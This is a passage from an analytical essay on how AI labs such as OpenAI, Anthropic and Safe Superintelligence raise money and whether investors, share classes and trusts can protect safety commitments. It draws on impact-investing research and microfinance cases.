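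The complexity of OpenAI's structure may have contributed. OpenAI complained in its letter that its investors and employees did not hold "traditional and easy-to-understand" equity, and the recapitalization both fixed that and removed the caps. Offering an ordinary share with a plain limit on its total return would have helped show whether investors objected to the complexity or to the limit, but OpenAI did not try this. SoftBank's condition suggests that the limit on returns was the problem, since SoftBank paid in full while the non-profit, surely the most unusual part of the structure, stayed in charge.

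The cap was also easy to remove because the people who could change it needed the money. The non-profit's board was responsible both for protecting the residual and for keeping OpenAI competitive. The public, who would have benefited from the residual in the future, took no part in the negotiations. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the non-profit before March 2026, nor of any grants it had made. A charity that already depended on income from the residual might have fought harder to keep it.

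### Did the cap ever change a safety decision?

Nothing on the public record shows that the cap protected OpenAI's safety commitments. No investor is known to have accepted a delay because of a cap, and OpenAI has not credited the cap with any decision to hold back a model. Such an effect would be hard to see from outside, because there would be no public record of an investor choosing not to complain. But the effect was probably small, because until investors came close to their limits, they gained from growth just as uncapped investors would have. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and Microsoft could receive up to $92 billion.

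Capped returns also did not prevent conflict in November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Altman and hundreds of employees, whose own returns were capped, said they would leave for Microsoft. They may have acted out of loyalty to Altman or belief in the work. The cap had not made them indifferent to the company's future, and could not have done so at that stage because most of their possible gains were still to come.

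The cap's most visible effect on safety came when OpenAI removed it. A charity can't give up an asset that large without scrutiny, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to stop the exchange. OpenAI therefore had to negotiate with them for nearly a year. The agreement it signed with the California Attorney General (2025) the day before the recapitalization made the state's consent conditional on terms that included some about safety.

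## Can a lab choose investors who share its aims?

OpenAI's new investors made part of their investment conditional on the company ending its cap on returns. A lab might avoid such a condition by raising money only from people who want it to keep its safety commitments. Anthropic nearly did this in its first two years, when it needed so little money that such people could supply it.

### The first investors

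Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. The founders could judge from his record whether his concern about AI safety was sincere. He had co-founded a research centre on catastrophic risks at Cambridge in 2012 and had funded AI safety research for years, when there was no money to be made by calling AI dangerous.

Other early backers had different reasons. Kantrowitz's *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invested in Amodei more than in his concept. Schmidt said that an investor at that stage has "essentially no data" and has to judge the people. He had expected a very small research company, and remarked that Anthropic had since become "a normal company". Amodei's pitch was also partly commercial. He told investors that his team could build leading models at a tenth of the usual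 cost, which would appeal to people with no interest in safety.

### What happened to FTX's shares

Sam Bankman-Fried was rich, identified as an effective altruist and said he worried about AI. In 2021 his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested a reported $500 million in Anthropic, four times as much as the company's whole first round had raised, for a 13.56% stake. Amodei told Kantrowitz that Bankman-Fried's optimism about AI and interest in safety had made him a good fit. But Amodei had also seen enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. Bankman-Fried's conduct, he said, "turned out to be much, much, much more extreme and bad" than he had imagined.

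FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The exchange's new managers had to sell its assets to repay customers and other creditors. By early 2024, its stake in Anthropic had shrunk to 7.84% because Anthropic had issued new shares to others. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the managers asked the bankruptcy court for permission to sell the stake by auction or privately. Their lawyers kept the target price secret to avoid discouraging "higher and better offers". Accepting a lower price from a buyer who cared more about safety would have left less money for FTX's victims.

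A judge approved the sale in February (Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*). The managers sold in two batches, both at about $30 a share:

| | First sale, March 2024 | Second sale, about two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 29.5 million | 15 million |
| Proceeds | $884 million | $452 million |
| Largest buyer | ATIC Third International Investment, Abu Dhabi: 16.6 million shares for $500 million | G Squared, a venture capital firm: 4.5 million shares for about $135 million |
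| Other buyers | Jane Street, a trading firm ($100 million), Fidelity funds, the Ford Foundation and others, 24 buyers in all | Fund FG-BLU and more than a dozen others |

The figures for the first sale come from The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, and those for the second from Bitcoinist. According to BTW Media, ATIC is linked to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) in the United Arab Emirates. ATIC ended up with more than a third of FTX's former Anthropic shares, or nearly 3% of the company.

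Anthropic still had some say over the buyers. Its executives ruled out Saudi investors during the sale, citing national security, according to unnamed sources in a CNBC report that The Block relayed. CryptoRank, a less reliable cryptocurrency site, reported that the founders had a right to challenge buyers but did not plan to use it against Mubadala. So Anthropic could keep out a buyer it strongly objected to, but it could not insist on buyers who shared its aims. Of the named buyers, only the Ford Foundation, a charity, had an obvious motive besides profit.

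There is no sign that FTX's managers or the new shareholders tried to change Anthropic's safety policies. Bankman-Fried's creditors would have had little power to do so anyway, because Anthropic had withheld votes from his shares even though it chose him as an investor partly for his views.

### How the need for money outgrew the supply of believers

Anthropic's later rounds were far too large for a few wealthy sympathisers.

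| Date | Money raised | Value of the company | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $124 million | – | Tallinn (leader), Moskovitz, Schmidt |
| 2021 | $500 million | about $3.7 billion, implied by the size of the stake | FTX |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ (leader), Fidelity, Lightspeed, pension and sovereign funds |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Part of a pool of over 200 |
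| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia (leaders) |
| November 2026 | $81.3 billion | – | The public |

The May 2026 round, which the law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2026) described in a notice about its clients, was more than 500 times the size of Tallinn's. The last row is the public listing, excluding the extra shares the underwriters sold afterward (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Even an investor who put in $100 million in 2021 and kept every share would have owned a shrinking fraction of the company, as FTX did.

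By March 2026 Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors (Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*). Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, reported roughly 270 investors besides the very largest. The six investors she asked disagreed about whether Anthropic was right to refuse to lift limits on military uses of its models.

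### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 Amodei told staff in a Slack message, which WIRED obtained, that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that the plan would probably enrich "dictators" and wrote, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it."

The plan fit poorly with Anthropic's earlier positions. The company had turned away Saudi buyers the year before. Amodei had also written that "democracies need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives, as The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* pointed out.

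His main argument was that the region had, by his estimate, $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay among the leading labs without some of it. Anthropic had opposed building the largest AI data centres in the Gulf because whoever hosts the hardware might one day seize or misuse it, but he argued that a purely financial stake gives its owner no such power. He also argued that a company can consistently want a rule for everyone and decline to follow it alone once it has failed. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, in a passage quoted by The American Bazaar.

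Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning its principles when keeping them would cost it money. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the message with the company's founding promise to put safety first. Kurko's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (2025) called the move an ethical reversal but allowed that the dilemma might be unavoidable for AI companies.

Amodei's distinction between money and control is reasonable, but as he admitted, an investor who might join the next round has some influence over a company that hopes it will. His last argument is more worrying for anyone relying on a lab's promises, because it would excuse a company from almost any commitment that its rivals don't share. Anthropic reasoned in much the same way seven months later, when it dropped its promise to pause.

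The Qatar Investment Authority joined the September 2025 round about six weeks after the message leaked. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was among the significant investors in the May 2026 round, according to an announcement by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, which also invested. Each was one of many investors, and neither is known to have asked Anthropic to weaken a safety commitment. A state fund with no need for quick profits may be a more patient shareholder than an American hedge fund. The objection to Gulf money was mainly about whom it would enrich and empower, rather than whether the investors would press for faster releases.

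In hindsight, the Gulf money looks less necessary than Amodei feared. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from its registration document. But most of the cash had arrived after Amodei's message, and Anthropic had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. In July 2025 it was unprofitable and could not have known that investors would soon be competing to buy its shares. The episode shows how a lab can lower its standards for investors because of a forecast of what it will need, even if the forecast proves too pessimistic.

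### Saying the right thing

ICONIQ, an investment firm that manages money for wealthy families, led Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. In the announcement (Anthropic, 2025), ICONIQ partner Divesh Makan said that the investment reflected "our belief in their values" and in the company's ability to shape responsible AI. He may well have meant it, but the same announcement reported that Anthropic's revenue, projected over a year, had grown from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in eight months. An investor who cared only about money would have wanted the shares just as much and had good reason to say the same thing.

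Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five investors who want to buy shares would accept a real loss to protect a lab's safety commitments. All of them say they share the lab's values, and so do 95% of the others, because they lose nothing by saying so and might get a larger allocation. Out of 100 investors, 96 then say they share the lab's values, and 20 of those would accept the loss. Hearing an investor say this should raise the lab's estimate that the investor would accept the loss from 20% to about 21%.

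The statement could be tested only when a commitment threatened the value of ICONIQ's shares. That happened within six months, during the dispute over military uses. ICONIQ and another investor, Lightspeed, contacted fellow shareholders to look for a solution. Their action is hard to interpret, since an investor might do this either to help Anthropic hold firm or to help it back down.

Sincere investors can also want safety for different reasons. One who joined a $750 million round in 2023 told Mathews that AI models would never succeed unless people could trust them. That investor would support testing that makes a product more reliable, but might not support a long delay to guard against a danger that customers never notice. A lab that asks investors only whether they care about safety can't tell which of them would disagree with it over an expensive decision.

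Better evidence would be a financial sacrifice that an insincere investor would be unlikely to make, such as years of earlier donations or accepting a lower return when better offers are available. Tallinn had made such donations. A fund that pays the market price for shares in a fast-growing company doesn't provide this evidence, because it gives up nothing.

### Whose money is it?

Most of the money in the later rounds was invested by managers on behalf of other people. The September 2025 investors included the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, funds run by BlackRock and two divisions of T. Rowe Price. Their managers owe legal duties to teachers, savers and other clients. A manager who admires Anthropic's caution can't give up clients' money for it unless the clients agreed beforehand to accept less, as they do in some kinds of impact investing. The managers of FTX's estate were an extreme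 case, because their clients were fraud victims waiting to be repaid.

Venture capital funds also have a limited life, usually about ten years. They then have to sell their holdings or hand the shares to their backers, so even a fund that shares the lab's aims will eventually pass its stake to someone else.

A lab may not know who has put money into the funds that buy its shares. In 2023 Sanabil, a Saudi state-owned investment company, published a list of firms whose funds it had invested in, which Fortune (2023) reproduced. The list included G Squared, the largest buyer in the second FTX sale, as well as ICONIQ, Dragoneer and Greenoaks. This doesn't prove that Saudi money bought Anthropic shares, because these firms run many funds and Sanabil may have backed different ones. Still, refusing Saudi Arabia as a direct shareholder, as Anthropic did in 2024, would not by itself have stopped Saudi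 Arabia from profiting. To rule that out, a lab would have to ask each fund for the names of its backers and turn down any fund that refused.

### Controlling who buys next

A private company can use contracts to keep its shares from reaching people it didn't choose. It can require its board to approve every sale. It can reserve a right of first refusal, which lets the company or its existing investors buy the shares on the terms an outsider has offered. It can also forbid special-purpose vehicles, which are companies that hold shares for many smaller investors, each of whom owns part of the vehicle rather than the shares.

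In May 2026 Anthropic warned that any sale of its stock, "or any interest in Anthropic stock", was void without its board's approval, and it named eight trading platforms (Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026)). Two, Hiive and Forge, replied that they arranged only company-approved sales. Axios noted that most start-ups require board approval for sales of common stock, which founders and staff usually hold, and that they often have a right of first refusal. Restrictions on preferred stock, which investors usually buy, are less consistent.

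These terms work well for blocking a named buyer but less well for controlling who benefits. One of the investors Mathews interviewed in 2026 had recently sold, and others had bought in through investment vehicles. People who buy through vehicles usually have no direct vote or contact with the lab, which limits the harm they can do, but the lab may not know how many there are or what they want.

A right of first refusal is also expensive to use. To keep all of FTX's shares from new owners in early 2024, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.3 billion at a time when it needed money for computing, or persuade friendly investors to pay instead. At its May 2026 valuation, buying back 1% of the company would have cost nearly $10 billion.

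Non-voting shares can also gain votes when they are sold. Under the terms Anthropic set out for its listing, the non-voting shares held mainly by business partners generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A company might accept this because investors pay more for shares they can easily resell.

Anthropic didn't rely on sympathy even from the shareholders most likely to offer it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities that held Anthropic shares gave Amodei the right to cast their votes through irrevocable agreements, which were among the contracts filed for the listing.

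### After the listing

Restrictions on who can buy a company's shares largely end when the shares start trading publicly. Companies usually make existing shareholders wait before selling, but only for some months. Anthropic let employees sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026).

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for ordinary individuals (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Some of them may have bought because they admire its approach to safety, but Anthropic had no way to select for that. Index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, may also invest, and many Americans would then own shares through their retirement plans (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). These funds would own Anthropic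 because of its size and would hold its less cautious rivals for the same reason.

Anthropic could still choose the buyers in a $26 billion private sale held alongside its listing. It sold non-voting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft (Zinner 2026, in *Anthropic After the IPO*). Most of them already supplied it with chips or computing, so their clearest shared interest with Anthropic was its growth.

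### A lab with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. The lab planned to release no product until it had built a safe AI more capable than people, so it would have no launch dates to meet or customers to lose. The founders said that this business model would leave safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

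Having no products deals with one source of pressure better than Anthropic's approach does. Injuries in the metal mines rose when each hour of lost production became more expensive, and a lab without products loses no sales by pausing. But it also has no income, so investors have to fund everything it spends. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024 from backers including the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, and another $2 billion in 2025 in a round led by Greenoaks, at a valuation of $32 billion.

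Those investors had agreed to wait for a return, which is a harder test than praising a lab's values but doesn't necessarily mean they would put safety first. Sequoia and Greenoaks later helped lead Anthropic's May 2026 round, and Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI. A firm that owns parts of competing labs is probably betting that AI will be very profitable, whichever approach to safety wins.

Investors can also lose patience before a lab has finished its work. If Safe Superintelligence needs more money before it has anything to sell, investors will have to judge its progress without revenue, and they could insist on a product before they invest more. A buyer may give them a chance to sell their shares sooner. In 2025 Meta tried to acquire the lab, and Sutskever refused. Gross, then its chief executive, left to join Meta.

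## What do studies of impact investing show?

Nobody has measured how much profit an AI lab's sympathetic investors would give up for safety. Economists have asked a similar question about impact investors, who want a social result as well as a financial return. These investors mostly care about poverty, pollution or jobs and usually invest through funds whose managers choose the companies.

### How much return they give up

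*Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) compared 159 impact funds with 4,500 ordinary venture capital funds that started between 1995 and 2014. It counted a fund as an impact fund only if the fund stated a social aim alongside its financial one. One impact fund built care homes for the elderly, and another backed companies run by women or minorities in north Texas.

The impact funds returned an average of 3.7% a year, compared with 11.6% for the ordinary funds. Part of the gap arose because impact funds invested more in Africa and Latin America and much less in information technology. After adjusting for region, industry, size, starting year and the manager's number of earlier funds, Barber and colleagues estimated the gap at 4.7 percentage points. They had return figures for only 76 of the impact funds.

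A poor return may be a disappointment rather than a sacrifice, so they also estimated what investors had expected. They forecast each fund's return, mainly from the record of its manager's earlier funds, and then looked at which funds about 3,500 investors chose. Suppose *β* measures how strongly a higher expected return attracts investors to a fund, and *δ* how strongly a social aim attracts them. The return they will give up for the social aim is then

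*δ*/*β*.

Barber and colleagues measured returns by a fund's rank among similar funds. Their main estimate was 0.591/3.354, or about 0.18, which means the average investor was equally happy with an impact fund expected to finish at the 41st percentile and an ordinary one expected to finish at the 59th. This means giving up about 3.7 percentage points of return a year. A version that let different kinds of investor make different forecasts gave 2.5 points. With a 3.7-point difference, $100 becomes about $214 after ten years at 7.9% a year, compared with about $300 at 11.6%.

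Investors might have chosen impact funds because they wrongly expected ordinary returns. Barber and colleagues doubt this, because investors who had invested in an impact fund before were more likely to choose another. But enthusiasts would invest again anyway, and a venture fund's performance takes years to become clear.

Some of the gap may also exist because impact funds are less risky. Investors normally accept a lower return from investments that fall less when the stock market falls. *The Risk and Return of Impact Investing Funds* (Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau, 2022) found that impact funds moved less with the market than comparable private funds did, especially venture capital funds. After adjustment for this difference, impact funds did worse than the stock market but no worse than similar private funds. The study had cash-flow records for 94 funds, according to Alternative Credit Investor's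 *Private market impact fund performance akin to venture capital* (2024).

If, for example, shares earn five percentage points a year more than safe bonds, a fund that moves one and a half times as much as the market should earn 2.5 points a year more than a fund that moves in step with it. That difference is as large as the lower estimate of the return impact investors gave up. As a group, they probably did give up some return, but 3.7 points looks like a high estimate.

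### Who accepts less

The average differed widely by type of investor. Barber and colleagues found that development organisations, public pension funds, and banks and insurers gave up between 2.5 and 6.2 percentage points of return a year. Foundations gave up a little in some versions of the analysis. University endowments, private pension funds and wealth managers gave up nothing measurable. The same was true of a group that combined corporations with sovereign wealth funds such as the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority.

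Some of the investors who accepted lower returns did so because of legal or political pressure rather than conviction. US banks have a legal obligation to serve poorer neighbourhoods, and public pension funds face political pressure to create local jobs. Investors under this kind of pressure strongly preferred impact funds close to home. But where the law required managers to put their clients' financial interests first, the estimated willingness to accept lower returns was 4.2 to 6.7 points smaller.

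Many of Anthropic's later investors were asset managers, corporations or sovereign wealth funds, which are the kinds of investor that gave up little or no return in research on impact investing. Public pension funds look more promising, but a fund that accepts a lower return to create jobs in its own state has no similar reason to accept a delay at an AI lab.

All these investors also agreed to their sacrifice at the start, when they committed money for about ten years. A lab needs investors who will accept an unexpected loss later, perhaps when a rival has just released a better model.

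### Paying for the label

Even investors who willingly pay for a good cause may not consider how much good they do. *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2023) tested this in an experiment. It compared what investors would pay for an investment with a social benefit and for a financially identical one without it (Heeb and Koelbel, 2021, slides).

Investors paid substantially more for the sustainable investment, but not significantly more when its benefit was larger. The same was true of dedicated impact investors. When investors could compare several sustainable investments, they paid more for those with larger benefits, but they responded to the relative benefit rather than the absolute amount. Choosing a sustainable investment made them feel good regardless of how much it achieved.

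Many investors also overestimate the impact of their money. In *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing* (2025), Heeb, Kölbel and Weder asked ordinary investors and academic experts how much of an average person's carbon footprint a €10,000 green investment would offset. The median answer was 10% among investors and 2% among experts, whose most common answer was zero.

If lab investors behave the same way, a reputation for safety will attract them, but they may not notice when the lab weakens a particular commitment. They may be satisfied as long as the lab still looks safer than its rivals.

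### When a sympathetic investor changes a company

*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2024) explains why investors' good intentions may have no effect. In its model, a company chooses between a dirty production method and a clean one that costs more. Ordinary investors have plenty of money and will fund whichever method is more profitable. The figures below are invented.

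| Per unit produced | Dirty | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Cost | 80 | 90 |
| Profit | 20 | 10 |
| Harm to other people | 30 | 5 |
| Profit minus harm | −10 | 5 |

A fund that only wants its own holdings to be clean will buy companies that would have been clean anyway, so it loses no money but doesn't change how any company operates. If becoming clean would reduce a dirty company's profit by 10 units, the fund has to make up those 10 units to get the company to change.

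An owner with a conscience makes this cheaper. Suppose the owner minds harm to others a fifth as much as losing the same amount of money. The switch prevents 25 units of harm, which is worth 5 to the owner, so the fund only has to cover the other 5. In general, if *π* is profit, *φ* is harm and *γ* is the weight the owner gives to harm, the fund must give up

(*π*<sub>D</sub> − *π*<sub>C</sub>) − *γ*(*φ*<sub>D</sub> − *φ*<sub>C</sub>),

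where D and C stand for dirty and clean.

This formula assumes that the company can raise as much money as it wants. Oehmke and Opp show that when money is limited, an owner who would choose clean production if they were using only their own money may switch to dirty production after raising money from ordinary investors, because those investors will fund it on a larger scale. A lab's founders could face the same temptation if investors offered to fund a much bigger model on condition that the lab spend less time testing it.

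Oehmke and Opp suggest dividing the company's shares into two classes. A sympathetic fund pays more than the market price for shares that control how the company produces, and ordinary investors pay a fair price for the rest. An AI lab could sell non-voting shares to the ordinary investors, but someone would have to pay more than the market price for the voting shares.

The model also assumes that investors can observe the company's choice and write it into a contract, which is much harder when the choice is how thoroughly to test for safety. Chowdhry, Davies and Waters (2018) studied companies that cannot credibly promise to pursue a social goal. As Oehmke and Opp summarise their result, socially minded people should support such a company by investing in it rather than subsidising it in some other way. Unlike a donor, an investor takes a share of the profits, which leaves the owners with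 less to gain from neglecting the social goal. For an AI lab, this would work only if the investment reduced the share of profits going to the people who make safety decisions.

### What the contracts require

*Contracts with (Social) benefits* (Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues, 2021) examines 207 legal documents from 53 impact funds to see what the funds had promised. Nearly all the funds had committed to some specific action. For example, 77% had to consider social impact when they vetted investments, and 72% had to measure it.

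But only 9% tied managers' pay to social results, while 83% gave managers a share of the profits, most often the usual 20%. Economists have long warned that people who are paid only for the part of their job that is easy to measure may neglect the rest. This matters less when profit and social results rise together, as they do for a company that sells solar power in poor villages. But a company that promises to hire people with criminal convictions could drop the promise and stay in business, and might even earn more. An AI lab's promise to delay a dangerous model is more like the hiring promise.

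Brown, Klein and Wry (2025) surveyed 222 impact fund managers for *Operationalizing Impact* and found a similar imbalance. The managers rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about their funds, first for financial returns and then for social impact.

| Statement | Financial returns | Social impact |
|---|---|---|
| Our marketing emphasises this | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Our partners emphasise this | 4.3 | 4.5 |
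| Expertise in this earns senior managers' respect | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Our staff are very well trained to assess this | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Contributing to this brings bonuses or promotions | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Managers' share of profits depends on this | 4.2 | 2.8 |

Brown and colleagues suggest that some funds exaggerate their social commitment, and that others hesitate to base pay on something so hard to measure. Only a quarter of the managers they contacted completed the survey.

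Impact funds partly make up for these incentives through oversight. In the funds studied by Geczy and colleagues, 94% gave their investors a place on an advisory committee. The study also covered 96 contracts between funds and the companies they invested in, about 80% of which guaranteed the fund a seat on the company's board. But the funds held only 21% of the votes on average and never a majority. Only 9% of the contracts gave them a right to information about social impact.

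Funds that aimed for market returns wrote the mission into 70% of these contracts, compared with 46% for funds that accepted lower returns. Geczy and colleagues suggest that people write stricter terms when their interests are further apart. Some missions may also need less protection because they are part of the business. Still, a lab that relies on investors' sympathy may put too little in writing, and later investors may not share that sympathy.

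### After the fund sells

Funds eventually sell their stakes, and only about 3% of the company contracts required the mission to continue after the sale. The best-known study of what happens after funds sell is *Great Expectations*, which the Wharton Social Impact Initiative, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published in 2015. It covered 53 funds and 557 investments.

ImpactAlpha's *Wharton* reports that in 40 of 42 completed sales, fund managers said the company's mission had survived. Two-thirds of those sales involved no contractual duty to preserve it. Impact investors also had little power to insist on preserving the mission, since they held at least half the board votes at only 23% of the companies, according to Net Impact's *Profits and Purpose*.

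The managers were judging their own work, however, and the researchers did not check what the companies did under their new owners. Cathy Clark, who directed an impact investing programme at Duke University, called the managers' confidence "a belief-based answer, not a data-driven answer". Many of the managers said they had picked companies whose mission was part of the business, which would give a buyer a commercial reason to keep it. That may well be true of solar power, but a buyer has no commercial reason to keep a promise that reduces its profits.

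The study also found that, among successful sales by funds seeking market returns, those that kept the mission earned 33.5% a year, against 35.0% for the whole group. We can learn very little from this about the cost of keeping a mission, because nearly every company in the group had supposedly kept it too.

A newer study by the ICM Institute, which is linked to an association of impact fund managers, looked at 230 sales and other exits and found that 81% met or exceeded the investors' social goals (Morrison Foerster, 2023). Corporations or other strategic buyers bought more than half the companies. Ben & Jerry's would have looked like a success by this standard for two decades after Unilever bought it.

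Self-reporting is a problem across the field. Maoz Brown told Knowledge at Wharton that impact investors report their results more often to advertise success than to find out where they are falling short.

### Microfinance

Microfinance lenders make very small loans to poor people, often women with tiny businesses. Many started as charities and became companies to raise more money, which makes them a useful test of whether commercial investors change an organization's mission.

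Compartamos began in Mexico in 1990 as a charity's lending programme. In 2000 it became a for-profit company with about $6 million from the charity, an American non-profit called ACCION, the World Bank's investment arm and some individuals. In April 2007 these shareholders sold 30% of the company to the public for about $450 million, none of which went to the company. They had earned roughly 100% a year on their investment.

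Much of this wealth came from borrowers, who paid interest of more than 80% a year. Muhammad Yunus, the founder of Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and the best-known advocate of microfinance, said Compartamos had become the kind of moneylender that microfinance was supposed to replace. Defenders of Compartamos replied that high profits had paid for its growth from about 60,000 borrowers to more than 600,000 in six years.

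Commercial shareholders were not solely to blame for these rates, because Compartamos charged them before its listing, when organisations with a social purpose owned about two-thirds of it. Those owners could justify the rates on the grounds that profits paid for growth and growth served the poor. A lab's sympathetic investors could accept a faster release for a similar reason if they believe the lab must keep up with its rivals to make AI safer.

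In India, SKS Microfinance changed from a non-profit to a company in 2005, took investment from the venture firm Sequoia, and raised about $350 million when it listed its shares in 2010. Within months, the state of Andhra Pradesh restricted microfinance after reports that aggressive lending and debt collection had driven borrowers to suicide. SKS denied responsibility. Pressure to grow before the listing may have made its lending riskier, but competitors that had not listed were also expanding quickly.

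Microfinance as a whole looks better than these two cases. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) studied lenders in many countries over 11 years. Its main measure was loan size, since larger loans usually go to better-off customers, and it found no general increase. But lenders tended to make larger loans as their average profits rose. Loan size doesn't capture interest rates or harsh debt collection, which were the main complaints against Compartamos and SKS.

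### How much sympathetic money exists

Impact investing in private markets totaled more than $33 billion in 2019, according to Geczy and colleagues, spread across over 13,000 deals averaging about $2.5 million each. Anthropic raised nearly twice that total in its May 2026 funding round. The market may have grown since 2019, but much of its money is reserved for particular regions or causes.

Oehmke and Opp give one reason for the shortage. Everyone benefits when a company does less harm, whoever pays for it, so a self-interested investor will leave the sacrifice to others. A state-owned fund could solve this by investing on behalf of all of a country's citizens. Investors who enjoy having done their part could also help, though the experiment by Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues suggests that many of them would be just as happy if their investment did less good.

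Sympathetic investors would not need to supply all of a lab's money, as long as they covered the profit lost by choosing the safer course. A foundation might be able to afford that at a small company, but at a lab with billions of dollars in revenue, a single long delay could cost more than most foundations own.

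## Who decides at a lab whose investors have few or no votes?

Ordinary investors supply most of a large lab's money, and few of them would accept a real loss for safety. A lab can take their money without giving them much say, but then someone else has to hold the votes. At Anthropic, the co-founders and a group of trustees choose the directors between them, and employees vote on a few matters. At OpenAI, a charity chooses the directors.

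### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic adopted its current share structure for its listing in November 2026. It had first asked its existing shareholders to approve a special class of shares that would give the founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The table gives the terms in the registration document Anthropic filed in October. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, has the same terms. The "general vote" covers matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of any director the Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't choose.

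| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | One per share, but only 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
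| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. On those figures, the seven founders together own roughly 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. They could give away 98%, leaving them with about 0.2% of Anthropic, and still keep their say over the Class F share and outvote everyone else.

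Giving shares away would also reduce, but not eliminate, the founders' financial interest in growth. At the listing price of $83, a founder who kept a fifth of those shares would have about $4 billion, and one who kept a fiftieth would have about $400 million.

### Who elects the seven directors

Before the listing, investors still had a seat on the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked out from the company's charter who had elected each director.

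| Seats | Directors in October 2026 | Who elected them before the listing | Who decides the election now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Holders of common stock | The founders, through Class F |
| 1 | Yasmin Razavi | Investors with voting preferred stock | The founders, through Class F |
| 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The Trust | The Trust, through Class T |

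The founders may go on electing an investor to the third seat, but investors can no longer insist on it.

The Trust's four seats are a majority of the authorised board, but a vacancy can leave its directors without a majority of those serving. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and by early October the Trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he and the directors who sided with him could have won a vote against all three of the Trust's directors. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

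Accounts differ on what else the Trust can do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the Trust could block important company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) pointed out that the registration document gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. The charter that loops read may explain the difference. It required Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then try to stop the action through the directors they had elected, and replace any director who refused.

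The trustees' power to choose directors is much less direct than a veto. They don't approve each model, and the directors they choose have the same duty as the others to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's purpose. One of those directors could reasonably vote to release a model that the trustees would have held back.

The Trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from needing an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board's safety and risk committee had two members in October, Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the Trust.

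### When the founders disagree or leave

The founders vote their Class F share as a group. If a majority of them can't agree, its votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose holders of 70% of the Class A shares support a proposal. If the founders unite against it, the proposal gets 70% of the Class A shares' 49.9% of the vote, or about 35% of the total, and fails. If the founders are deadlocked, it gets 70% of the total and passes.

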